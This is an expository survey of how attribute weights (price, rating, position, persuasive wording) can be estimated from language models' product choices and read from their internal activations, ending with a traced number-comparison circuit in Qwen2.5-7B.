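# Reading attribute weights from a language model's internal comparison of two products

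## What an attribute weight is, and where in a model it might be found

People have begun to use large language models, which are programs that continue text, to choose between products. A shopper might describe two pairs of headphones by price, customer rating and battery life, and ask which to buy. The answer depends more on some of these properties than on others, and an attribute weight is a number that measures how strongly a difference in one property affects the answer. Economists have long estimated such weights for human buyers from purchase records. Anyone who can run a language model on their own machine can also inspect every number it computes while producing an answer. Researchers can then ask whether the weights can be read from those numbers, and whether they match the model's stated reasons for its recommendation.

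Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) argue in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that economics now has to study language models as buyers, because the choices they make for users add up to market demand. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models the same choices between New York hotel rooms and found that they chose differently. In one pair, a three-star hotel in Hell's Kitchen cost $148 a night and had a guest score of 8.0, while a four-star hotel in Times Square cost $281 and had a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper room, and Gemma3 4B and Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. Across all the two-room tasks, the rooms GPT-5.4 chose averaged $247 a night, and those Phi-4 Mini chose averaged $393. Every model was given the same listings, so the gap must come from how each one weighed price against everything else.

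### The linear model of choice

In a head-to-head recommendation the prompt describes product A and product B by the same attributes, meaning properties on which the two can differ, and tells the model to answer with one letter. Before answering, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every piece of text that could come next. The choice margin is the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B". The linear model of choice assumes that this margin is a sum with one term per attribute:

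choice margin = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is A's value on attribute i minus B's value, divided by the attribute's range (the distance between the lowest and highest values under consideration), and wᵢ is the weight. The probability of the answer "A" then follows from the margin:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

A margin of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards one as the margin grows. With invented weights, the headphones work out like this:

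| Attribute | Range | A | B | Difference dᵢ | Weight wᵢ | Contribution wᵢdᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $50–250 | $90 | $130 | −0.20 | −3 | +0.60 |
| Rating | 3–5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | −0.10 | +4 | −0.40 |
| Battery life | 10–50 hours | 30 | 20 | +0.25 | +1 | +0.25 |

The margin is 0.45 and P(A) is about 0.61. Price has a negative weight because a high price counts against a product, so A's lower price counts in its favour. (Weights fitted to real models have the expected signs. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which dealt with hotel rooms, found a negative weight on price and positive weights on desirable features for every model.) Price decides this choice even though rating has the largest weight. If the two prices were equal, the margin would drop to −0.15 and P(A) to about 0.46, so B would win.

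A weight describes the model across many pairs of products, while a contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the difference, describes one pair. Rating has the largest weight in this model, but the two ratings differ by only a tenth of the range, which limits its contribution. The deciding attribute is the one whose contribution most favours the chosen product, but it does not have to be pivotal. If both headphones had a rating of 4.6, the contributions would be +0.60, 0 and +0.25. Price would still be the deciding attribute, but A would win without it.

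Weights also depend on the attribute ranges, which are a convention. If the price range is widened to $50–450, the same $40 gap shrinks from −0.20 to −0.10, so the weight has to change from −3 to −6 to keep the choices the same. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* gives the general rule that a greater range requires a greater weight, and reports that human subjects adjust their weights by less than the rule requires. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, people who rated importance directly gave weights that did not change with the range at all. "Rating matters more than price" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the ranges, and this will cause trouble later, when the person or program doing the rating never specifies any ranges.

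An exchange rate between attributes does stay the same when the range changes. In the example, −3 over $200 is −0.015 per dollar and +4 over two rating points is +2 per point, so one rating point offsets about $133. Kireyev uses a ratio of this kind to express what a model will pay for a better review score. The ratio also cancels the overall size of the weights. Doubling all three weights raises the margin to 0.90 and P(A) to about 0.71, so the model chooses more decisively, but one rating point still offsets about $133.

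### Why the formula fits a language model

For human buyers the logistic formula for P(A) rests on a guess about noise that nobody can observe. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that for a language model it describes how the program actually picks its next piece of text. The program raises e to the power of each logit, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one, a step called softmax. If only "A" and "B" are in play, this gives

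P(A) = e^(logit A) / (e^(logit A) + e^(logit B))

and dividing top and bottom by e^(logit A) yields the formula above, with the choice margin in the exponent. The quantity that an economist has to infer for a human buyer is thus one that a researcher can record from a single run of an open model.

Before the softmax, the program divides all logits by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the headphone margin of 0.45 acts like 0.90, so someone who sees only the sampled answers cannot tell a low temperature from doubled weights. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers "A", whether the margin is 0.45 or 45. Reading the raw logits avoids this problem because the program applies temperature only after the model has computed them.

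The sum over attributes is still an assumption, and models violate it to some degree. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option to another place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the other two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. Researchers account for a fixed lean towards the first option by adding a constant to the sum when they fit weights to choices. The effect of the third option is harder to account for, because the margin between two products then depends on more than those two products. This matters less when a model compares only two products, but it suggests that weights measured on pairs may not apply to a page of twenty listings.

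The attributes can also include how a product is presented. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) fits a model of shopping agents' choices that includes price and rating, as well as the product's position on the page and tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

### How a transformer reaches an "A" or a "B"

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying them, describes each of their parts. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there. The running total at a position is its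 residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position.

Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons produce the updates. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, reads from the vectors at those tokens in proportion to the scores, and adds the transformed result at the current position. MLP neurons work within a single position. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and adds another vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

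After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, which gives the logits. Leaving aside a step that rescales the vector first, the choice margin measures how far the final vector points along one direction, the column for "A" minus the column for "B". Because the residual stream is a running total, the margin splits into a share from each head and each MLP layer that wrote to the final position. These shares are divided by component rather than by attributes such as price, rating and battery life, and one head may well carry several attributes at once.

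In the headphone prompt, "$90" and "$130" are at different positions and the model answers at the end, so attention heads have to carry information about each price forward. The model need not compare the prices directly, though. A weight times a difference equals the difference of two weighted values, so a model could score each product separately and raise the logits for "A" and "B" accordingly. The comparison would then happen only when one logit is subtracted from the other. This model would give the same answers as one that first computed which product was cheaper and by how much. Choices alone therefore cannot show which design a model uses, but the design determines where to look for a weight.

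### Probes, patching, steering and circuits

One tool for looking inside a model is a probe, a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict some quantity from activations. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a case close to product comparison. The researchers recorded which of two tasks a model chose, over many pairs, fitted a utility score to every task, and trained a linear probe to predict those scores from the activations. This probe predicts how much the model favours a whole option, with no breakdown by attribute. If a probe for a single attribute works, its direction in activation space is a candidate attribute direction, meaning one along which the attribute's value is encoded.

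A good probe shows that information is present in a model but not, as Zhang and colleagues stress, that the model uses it. Someone could train an excellent probe for battery life on a model whose recommendations don't depend on battery life.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the prompt twice, for example with A at $90 and then at $190, copies the activation at one layer and position from the $190 run into the $90 run, and lets that run finish. On the weights above, the real price change would move the margin from 0.45 to −1.05. If the copied activation produces most of that fall, then most of the price effect passes through that layer and position. Steering is cruder but more flexible. The researcher keeps the prompt the same, adds a chosen vector to the activations, such as a step along the price direction, and observes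 the output.

A circuit is the set of components that together carry out a particular computation. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) traced such a circuit for picking the larger of two numbers. Comparing two numbers is not enough to decide which product is better, though, and a circuit for one attribute doesn't show how the model combines several.

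### A weight need not be stored anywhere

An attribute weight may exist only as the sensitivity of the model's output to an input, with no stored entry that reads "price: −3". Suppose that one attention head passes the price difference on to the output with a factor of −5, and that an MLP layer further up cancels part of it with a factor of +2. The margin then moves by −3 for each full range of price, as in the table, but a search inside the model for the number −3 would find nothing.

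Sensitivities can still be measured. Let g be the gradient of the margin at some activation, which lists how fast the margin rises per unit of increase in each number of the vector. Let v be the change in that activation when the price difference grows by one full range. For small changes, the dot product g · v gives the part of the price weight that runs through this activation, scaled up to a full range. It leaves out effects that take other routes. Zhang and colleagues also caution that gradients are local, so a large change can have a very different effect from the one the gradient predicts. This matters for products because some of the models Kireyev tested respond to proportional price differences, so that a $20 discount counts for more at $100 than at $800. Such a model has no single weight per dollar, because its sensitivity to a dollar's difference changes with the price level.

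A model might also store the weight explicitly. If the shopper writes that money is tight, an activation might encode "price is important here", and later layers might scale the price difference by it. Researchers could then look for a direction that represents the weight itself, separate from the directions that represent the prices, and steer along it to change how much price affects the model's choice. Experiments are needed to determine which arrangement a given model uses, or whether it uses a mixture, and a method that can detect only stored weights will miss any that are not stored this way.

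### Revealed, internal and stated weights

"The weight on price" can now refer to three quantities. The revealed weight is how much a difference in price shifts the choice margin, estimated from many choices. The internal weight is the same quantity estimated from the activations. The stated weight is the importance the model says it gave to price. Economists and marketing researchers have long distinguished what people say they prefer from what they choose, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies that distinction to language models. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) applies it to attribute weights by estimating weights from a model's "A" and "B" answers and comparing them with the weights the same model reports. The internal weight has no counterpart in the older literature because nobody could measure it in a shopper.

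If revealed and internal weights agree, the researcher has probably found a part of the model that affects the choice, though the two would also correlate if the activations contained relevant information that the model didn't use. If they disagree, the internal estimate is more likely to be wrong. The activations produce the margin, so a complete account of them must reproduce the model's behaviour. An account that doesn't has either missed a pathway that affects the choice or included information the model doesn't use. The revealed weights can also be wrong. If the prompts tend to list the cheaper product first, for example, a preference for the first option can look like a dislike of high prices.

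Report faithfulness is the agreement between a model's stated and revealed weights. It is easy to misjudge, as the headphones example shows. Suppose the model's explanation for choosing A is that price counted for 48 percent, rating for 32 and battery life for 20. These figures exactly match each attribute's share of the contributions to this choice. But the weights in the table, ignoring signs, divide as 37.5, 50 and 12.5 percent, so the explanation misstates the weights and even gets their order wrong. A researcher who had not settled whether the question was about weights or contributions would mark the explanation wrong.

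A match can also mislead. A model could report a heavy weight on price without any access to its own workings, because it has learned from text that most buyers prefer low prices. Plunkett and colleagues guard against this by training models on random weights, so that a model is as likely to end up favouring low ceilings in a flat as high ones.

Comparing a model's stated weights with its internal weights checks its explanation more directly against the mechanism. If the stated weights match those revealed by the model's choices but the internal estimate differs from both, the internal estimate is again the most likely to be wrong. If all three agree, the model's report describes the computation correctly, but the computation may not have produced the report. The report is grounded only if the same internal cause produced both the report and the choice.

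## Estimating the weights from the model's choices

Conjoint analysis, a marketing research method that long predates language models, shows people products that differ on several attributes at once and estimates the weight on each attribute from their answers. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), early studies asked people to score whole product descriptions. Louviere and Woodworth later had respondents pick one product from several, which is closer to real shopping and lets the analyst use discrete-choice models, which include the logistic formula for P(A).

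Applying the choice-based version to a language model produces the revealed weights that any reading of the activations has to reproduce. The researcher writes pairs of products whose attributes vary independently, shows the model each pair in both orders, records its answers and fits the weights to them. A mistake at any of these steps can make a correct reading of the activations look wrong.

### Writing the pairs

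Attributes are correlated in real listings, where four-star hotels tend to cost more than three-star ones. If the more expensive product in every pair also had the better rating, a model that kept choosing it might give ratings a large weight or give price none, and a regression could not distinguish the two. Kireyev therefore started from 179 real hotels but drew each hotel's price uniformly from its listed range every time it appeared. He also randomised the room type, cancellation terms and breakfast, and shifted the review score by up to 0.2 points. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* uses much the same method for eight kinds of ordinary goods, from toothpaste to washing machines. Its simulated shop multiplies every price by a random factor, shifts ratings and review counts, and assigns tags such as "Overall Pick" at random, so any extra sales of tagged products are an effect of the tag.

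Models also tend to favour a product because of its position, so researchers have to show each pair in both orders, a precaution called counterbalancing. Suppose the attributes give product X an advantage of 0.45 logits over product Y, as in the headphones example, and the model adds 0.80 to whichever product comes first. The margin in X's favour is then 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25 with X first and 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35 with Y first. The average of the two margins, 0.45, is the part due to the attributes, and half the difference between them, 0.80, is the part due to position. A researcher who always put X first would attribute the full 1.25 to its attributes.

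### Recording letters or probabilities

In the same example, the model at temperature zero picks whichever product comes first. Each product wins once, so the letters alone suggest indifference, although the attributes favour X in both orders.

Before fitting any weights, Kireyev checked how often each of his 28 models chose the option listed first, and five did so in 88 to 100 percent of tasks. He excluded those five because their answer letters carry almost no information about price or quality. When sampled at a temperature of 0.7, four of the five still chose the first option about 90 percent of the time or more, and the fifth became close to random. Kireyev used only the letters, but all five are open models, so someone could record their margins, which might change with price even when the letter doesn't.

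*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of how letters mislead in the other direction. In it, a price cut on Pampers raises a model's probability of choosing Pampers over Huggies from 0.49 to 0.51. At temperature zero the choice flips, so the model looks very sensitive to price. A rise from 0.01 to 0.49 would leave the choice at Huggies, and the model would look insensitive even though the change is 24 times as large.

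Repeated sampling would eventually recover the probabilities, but it takes more runs than reading them directly. Let b be the model's probability of answering "A" at the moment it answers, and score the sampled letter as 1 for "A" and 0 for "B". The variance of the letter is the variance of b from run to run plus the average of b(1 − b). The second term is sampling noise. A model that answers immediately has the same b every time, so reading b from a single run gives the exact probability. Estimating a probability of 0.6 to within three percentage points from sampled letters takes about a thousand runs. In a simulated demand study, Sun and Zhang needed about a twentieth of the computation when they used probabilities instead of sampled answers.

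If the model writes out its reasoning first, b depends on that reasoning. By the time the model reaches the letter, b may be close to 0 or 1, and the margin at that token then reflects the conclusion of the reasoning rather than the initial comparison. Sun and Zhang prove that the average of b over many runs still equals the true choice frequency, provided the program samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Researchers who want weights for models that reason first therefore have to average over runs. Those who want to match weights to activations will find it easier to ask for the letter straight away.

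Companies often don't release logits. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) had to leave GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its analysis of price and quality sensitivity for this reason. Much of the evidence on commercial shopping agents comes from the letter the model answers with or the product it clicks.

### Fitting the weights

If the model's answers were recorded as letters, logistic regression finds the weights and the constant for the first option that make those answers most probable. If logits were recorded, ordinary linear regression on the choice margin estimates the same weights and constant. When the model chooses from a page of eight products, each product's utility is the weighted sum of its attributes, and a softmax over the eight utilities gives the choice probabilities.

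At temperature zero, a model always outputs the likelier letter. If its choices also followed the linear sum exactly, larger weights would always fit better and the regression would have no finite solution. Kireyev's estimates are finite because the choices also depend on things his formula leaves out, such as the hotel's name. The overall size of his weights therefore reflects how well the formula predicts the letter, and it can't be read as logits inside the model. To compare revealed and internal weights in the same units, a researcher needs to fit the revealed weights to recorded margins.

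The analyst also has to choose the shape of each term. For price, Kireyev tried a straight line in dollars, a logarithm (so that a 10 percent cut counts the same at any price) and a version with a separate value for each tenth of the price range. Of the 21 models that clearly favored lower prices, the straight line fit ten better, the logarithm fit ten better, and one was a tie. The third version showed patterns that neither formula captures. Price did not affect the choices of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B up to about $200, but above that, higher prices made them less likely to choose a room. GPT-5.4 Nano slightly favored rooms priced just above the cheapest tenth over rooms within it, as if a very low price were a bad sign.

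### Ratios and money values

Kireyev's weights on log price run from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. This doesn't show that price matters 17 times as much in GPT-5.4's choices, because a model whose choices follow the attributes more closely gets larger weights on all of them. Models with a large price weight in *PriceBench* also tend to have a large weight on review scores (the correlation is 0.55). Only ratios of weights can be compared across models, because they don't depend on the overall size of a model's weights.

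Dividing by the price weight gives a money value. With a logarithmic price term, the utility lost per extra dollar at price p is the price weight divided by p, so a review point is worth

(review weight ÷ size of price weight) × p

dollars. At $250 a night, Kireyev gets $68 for Gemma2 9B, $107 for GPT-5.4 and $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. These values are unrelated to how decisively a model chooses, and they differ within one product line: the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano come out at $222 and $500. Studies of human bookings put a point at anywhere from nothing to about $61, though they measured it in different ways.

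The large figures need care, because the formula gives a slope at $250 and not the price rise that would actually cancel out a review point. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* uses the exact version. If a change adds some amount to a product's utility, the seller can multiply the price by

λ = e^(added utility ÷ size of price weight)

and leave the product exactly as attractive as before. For GPT-5.4 the exact rise for one review point is about $134, not far from $107. For Phi-4 Mini it is nearly $18,000, in a pool of hotels whose most expensive room costs $1,650. Phi-4 Mini clearly puts far more weight on reviews relative to price than GPT-5.4 does, but the dollar amount doesn't describe any trade it would make.

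Money values also depend on the prompt. Kireyev reran six models with different formats. Adding a mild description of the client raised Gemma2 9B's value from $70 to $215, and asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut its value from $1,020 to $147. The models kept roughly the same order in every format, so their ranking by how they trade price against reviews is fairly robust. But a revealed weight is a fair check on an internal weight only if both come from the same prompt.

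### What a seller's sentence is worth

A researcher can also find a price-equivalent without fitting a formula, by raising the price until the model switches. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, did this for sentences that a seller might add to a listing. They matched two products on price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price in eight steps from 0 to 26 percent. The price-equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses the product with the added sentence half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, counterbalancing position and which product got the sentence.

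At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a headphone advertised as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" every time. It also chose one with a neutral factual sentence nearly every time. Although the two sentences produced almost the same choice rate, the best-seller claim outweighed a larger price difference. GPT-4o stopped choosing the headphone with the neutral sentence at a premium of about 2 percent, and the one with the best-seller claim at about 13 percent, or $17 on a $130 product.

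The two measures can even rank wordings differently. "Only a few left in stock" won 95 percent of the time at equal prices but was worth a price premium of only 1.6 percent. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" won just 72 percent of the time against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" but was worth 22.3 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with a single price weight. A choice rate of 95 percent corresponds to a margin of 2.9 logits, so if a premium of 1.6 percent cancels it, each percent of price lowers the margin by about 1.8 logits. A rate of 72 percent corresponds to 0.94 logits, or about 0.04 logits per percent over a premium of 22.3 percent. The price weight would have to differ by a factor of more than 40 between two experiments on the same model and the same products. Buecheler and colleagues pooled their rates over six product pairs and both positions, which distorts this arithmetic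 somewhat, but the distortion would have to be very large for the linear model to hold.

Under that linear model, a price-equivalent is the sentence's weight divided by the price weight, so it can be very large just because the price weight is small. Nova Micro kept choosing the product with the best-seller claim even when it cost more than twice as much. But it also chose the more expensive of two otherwise identical products 44 percent of the time when the price difference was 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o. Nova Micro barely responds to price, so its high price-equivalent may not mean that the claim has an especially large weight.

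Some evidence supports adding contributions up. Buecheler and colleagues tested every combination of a best-seller claim, an expert recommendation and a scarcity claim on GPT-4o and found no interaction between them, though with only six product pairs they could have missed a moderate one. Other combinations did interact. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent on headphones and 1.9 percent on a coffee machine, so its weight depends on the product it describes.

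### Position effects that survive instructions

Counterbalancing removes a position effect from the estimated attribute weights, but the model's choices still depend on position, and this effect can be as large as that of any product attribute. In the simulated marketplace of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the cart. The study ran 500 random layouts for each kind of product. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of 113 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 91 percent for GPT-4.1, and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Column preferences also differed, with GPT-4.1 favouring the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

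The researchers then told the agents not to let position influence them and, in a third version, added that the user was price sensitive. These are the fitted weights:

| Model | Weight on | Default prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| | Log price | −1.74 | −1.76 | −5.64 |
| | Rating | 4.89 | 5.79 | 2.07 |
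| GPT-4.1 | Top row | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| | Log price | −1.59 | −1.75 | −9.24 |
| | Rating | 7.86 | 9.05 | 4.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row | 0.66 | 0.42 | −0.21 |
| | Log price | −1.96 | −2.04 | −6.61 |
| | Rating | 5.74 | 5.97 | 1.45 |

The instruction reduced the top-row effect a little in two models and by about a third in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect also appeared when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so reading the screenshot isn't the cause. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4's weight on being first rather than last was 2.01, and the instruction only lowered it to 1.95.

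An update can reverse a position effect. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly disfavoured the top row, but the official release favoured it. Revealed and internal weights therefore have to come from exactly the same version of a model.

### When a model follows a rule

The linear model assumes that a bigger advantage on an attribute affects the choice more. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that shopping agents often respond to which product is better on an attribute and much less to how much better it is. In each of over 80,000 trials across 17 models, the agent compared two product pages open in separate tabs and added one product to its cart. The pairs came from a catalogue and differed by at most 10 points out of 100 in rating and 50 percent in price.

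With these pairs, o4 Mini was 81.2 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was the higher-rated one. Thirty people who saw the same pairs were 5 points more likely to choose the higher-rated product, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Llama 4 Maverick was 30.2 points more likely to choose a product if it was the cheaper one, and this rose to 93.2 points when the researchers selected new pairs with equal ratings. The effect disappeared once they equalised the prices as well, so the agent had been responding to price itself and not to something correlated with it.

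Cherep and colleagues interpret the jump from 30.2 to 93.2 as a sign that the agent follows a hierarchical rule, choosing by rating and using price only to break ties. But fixed weights can also produce such a jump. Suppose the price difference contributes 3 logits and the rating difference contributes 5. With equal ratings, the cheaper product wins 95 percent of the time and the more expensive one 5 percent, a gap of 90 points. With a rating difference, the better-rated product wins 88 percent of the time when it is more expensive and almost 100 percent when it is cheaper, so being cheaper adds only 12 points. The price weight is the same in both cases. An attribute's effect in percentage points shrinks whenever another attribute has nearly settled the choice, which is a good reason to work with margins.

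Their test of the size of the gap is better evidence that the model follows a rule. In further trials, they varied the price and rating gaps systematically and found that even a doubled price made only a modest difference to the probability of choosing the cheaper product. A model that picks the higher-rated product whatever the gap has no exchange rate between rating and price. A regression would still estimate one, but the estimate would depend on which gaps the researcher included.

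*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* contains a similar discrepancy between its fitted weights and the results of another of its experiments. The researchers gave the agents pages of products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. In the default weights first fitted for Claude Sonnet 4, an extra 0.1 contributes 0.49 logits, less than half the value of the top row. With eight products in random positions, those weights predict that the model would choose the better-rated product about 18 percent of the time. It chose it 71 percent of the time. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor doesn't close the gap, because the position weights grow along with the rating weight, and the prediction stays under a third whatever the factor. So when rating was the only difference between the products, Claude Sonnet 4 must have given it much more weight relative to position than it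 did on pages where everything varied.

A researcher might estimate a weight from activations on simple pairs that differ in one attribute, then compare it with the weight revealed by the model's choices between realistic pairs that differ in many. The two weights could disagree even if both were correct.

### How context changes the weights

The table above shows a large context effect. Under the default prompt, an extra tenth of a star offset a 64 percent price increase in GPT-4.1's choices. When the prompt added that the user was price sensitive, it offset a 5 percent increase. Cherep and colleagues found even sharper changes when they described the user's priorities. Whichever attribute the description mentioned dominated the choice, and the others lost most of their effect.

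Sun and colleagues tested hints subtler than those users' stated preferences, in about 140,000 trials on 12 models. They wrote five versions of each of 100 products, rising in price and described quality, and asked models to choose between neighbouring versions. Each prompt gave either a hedonic reason for the purchase, such as a small treat after a reward, or a functional one, such as an ordinary purchase with no special occasion. Bordalo and colleagues' theory of human choice predicts that people in a hedonic frame of mind attend more to quality and less to price.

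A hint could work in two ways. It could make the more expensive product more attractive across the board, or it could change how strongly the model responds to price and quality. To separate them, the researchers varied the price of the premium product while keeping the descriptions fixed, then varied the descriptions while keeping the prices fixed. Leaving out the controls for product pair and order, they fitted

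margin = b₁H + b₂r + b₃Hr

where the margin is the logit for the premium product minus the logit for the standard one, H is 1 for a hedonic hint and 0 for a functional one, and r measures the price or quality gap on a log scale. The term b₁ is the across-the-board shift, b₂ is the model's sensitivity under a functional hint, and b₃ is how much a hedonic hint changes that sensitivity.

Every model chose the premium product more often after hedonic hints, on average more than twice as often. But models became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and hint. In 12 percent, both sensitivities changed in the opposite direction from the prediction, and in the rest, one of them did. Qwen 3 32B became more sensitive to both price and quality under one type of hedonic hint and less sensitive to both under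 another, which looks more like a change of scale than a change in priorities. The quality scores also came from a language model, GPT 5.4, which rated the descriptions, though its scores agreed closely with Claude's.

Sun and colleagues also found that hints shifted the margin more when the margin without a hint was near zero. If a hint simply added a constant to the margin, the shift would be the same number of logits however strongly the model already favored one product. Adding a constant for context therefore isn't enough to repair the linear model. The simplest remedy is to fit separate weights for each context. An internal method would then have to recover both the weights in each context and how they change between contexts.

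### The same product in different words

All of these estimates assume that a product can be reduced to a list of attribute values. If two descriptions give the same values, every difference dᵢ stays the same, and the linear model predicts the same choice. Alhamoud tested this in *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* with FramingBench, a benchmark that applies 19 persuasion techniques from advertising and communication research to the comparison articles shopping agents find on the web, without changing the products' specifications. All seven models changed their rankings, and the strongest technique put a target product first in 76 percent of cases.

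Sellers can influence a model's choices by rewriting a product's title alone. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a second model rewrote one product's title using only the product's real features. Most rewrites made no detectable difference, but a new title for a mousepad raised its share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. Buecheler and colleagues had a model rewrite one full description twelve times, keeping the facts and persuasive claims fixed. The price-equivalent ranged from 2.3 to 8.0 percent across the twelve versions.

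A researcher can treat a phrase as another attribute and give it a weight, as Buecheler and colleagues do, but only for phrases they thought to test. Any effect of the remaining wording goes into the noise or, if better-rated products tend to have better-written descriptions, into the weight on rating. An internal reading taken only from the tokens for price, rating and battery life has the same limitation. It could measure all three contributions correctly and still predict the wrong choice because an adjective in the description changed the model's decision.

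## How a model compares two values of one attribute

A revealed weight on price does not show how the model gets from "$90" and "$130" to a preference. One step may be to compare the two numbers directly. Hindupur and colleagues traced a simple version of that step in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. They showed the model one solved example and then a sentence to finish, such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Qwen answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

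### From 60 and 10 to an answer

Qwen splits numbers into single-digit tokens, and the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token. The activations at the last digit of 60 can therefore depend on that whole number, but not on the 10 that comes later. The last digit of 10 is the earliest token where the model can compare the two numbers.

By layer 13, the model has encoded the size of each number at that number's last digit. The activations for different numbers lie along a curve, and earlier research had suggested that models use such curves for addition. Hindupur and colleagues found that a single straight direction is enough to change the answer when the model compares numbers. At the position of 60, they call this direction u. The activation points further along u for larger numbers, a relationship the researchers summarise with a logarithm. At the position of 10,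 a direction called v₂ encodes the size of that number.

In layer 14, an attention head, head 14, brings the two together. From the position of 10 it attends to the position of 60, whatever number stands there, and adds information about it to the residual stream. The part of the activation that matters for the comparison is then

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where y₁ is 60, y₂ is 10, and the functions f₁ and f₂ turn each number into a distance along its direction.

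The head moves 60 from u to a new direction, v₁. This helps because if both numbers lay along the same direction with the same f, their sum would be f(60) + f(10), the same as for "10 and 60", and would not indicate which position held the larger number. The old direction u overlaps with v₂ far more than v₁ does. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is −0.08, so they are nearly perpendicular and the two numbers act as separate coordinates on a plane. A straight line across this plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. If f₁ and f₂ were the same logarithm, subtracting the second coordinate from the first would give log 60 − log 10, or log 6, which is positive because the first number is larger.

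Qwen appears to use two layers of MLP neurons to get the answer from the plane, although one linear step would be enough. In layer 14, individual neurons respond to limited regions of the plane. Some compare the numbers within a certain range, and others only detect whether the numbers fall in that range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. Across the whole range of two-digit numbers, they respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively when the first is, as with 60 and 10. Several of them write to a single direction in the residual stream that encodes only which position holds the larger number. The model later uses that position to produce the answer, 60.

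### Swapping numbers between two runs

The researchers mapped these directions using activations from 1,000 random pairs, each in both orders, for 2,000 ordered pairs in total. To test whether the model uses the directions, they ran interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that can copy a single component of an activation. For example, if one prompt asks about 60 and 10 and another about 3 and 10, copying the size of the first number from the 60 run into the 3 run makes the model answer 3 instead of 10.

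That answer is wrong for both prompts, but it shows that the model selects a position before it retrieves a number. The copied component makes the first number count as large, so the comparison neurons select the first position. The model then retrieves the number at that position, which is 3 in this prompt. If the patch had carried the value itself through to the output, the model would have answered 60. The scoring therefore counts a patch as successful only if the model names the small replacement number, so a patch that just copied in the old answer would fail.

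The table gives success rates on 400 held-out examples, scored on the whole number the model wrote. The two prompts differed in the first number in one set of trials (for example, 99 and 61 against 12 and 61) and in the second number in the other set.

| Component copied between runs | Success when the first number differs | Success when the second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | not tested |
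| v₁, in the output of head 14 | 46.0% | 0% |
| v₂, at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 78.5% |
| v₁ and v₂, as two separate patches | 67.5% | 88.0% |
| The whole v₁–v₂ plane, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Answer direction, layer 15 | 100% | 65.0% |

Replacing two of the 3,584 coordinates reverses most answers. The zeros are expected, because copying the first number's component can't change anything when the first number is the same in both runs. Success rose from 46 percent for head 14 to 71 percent when the researchers replaced the v₁ component in the residual stream after all the attention heads had added their output, which suggests that head 14 is not the only route for the first number. The answer direction in the last row came from trials in which the first number differed. It scored lower on the other trials, so it doesn't capture the outcome equally well in both cases.

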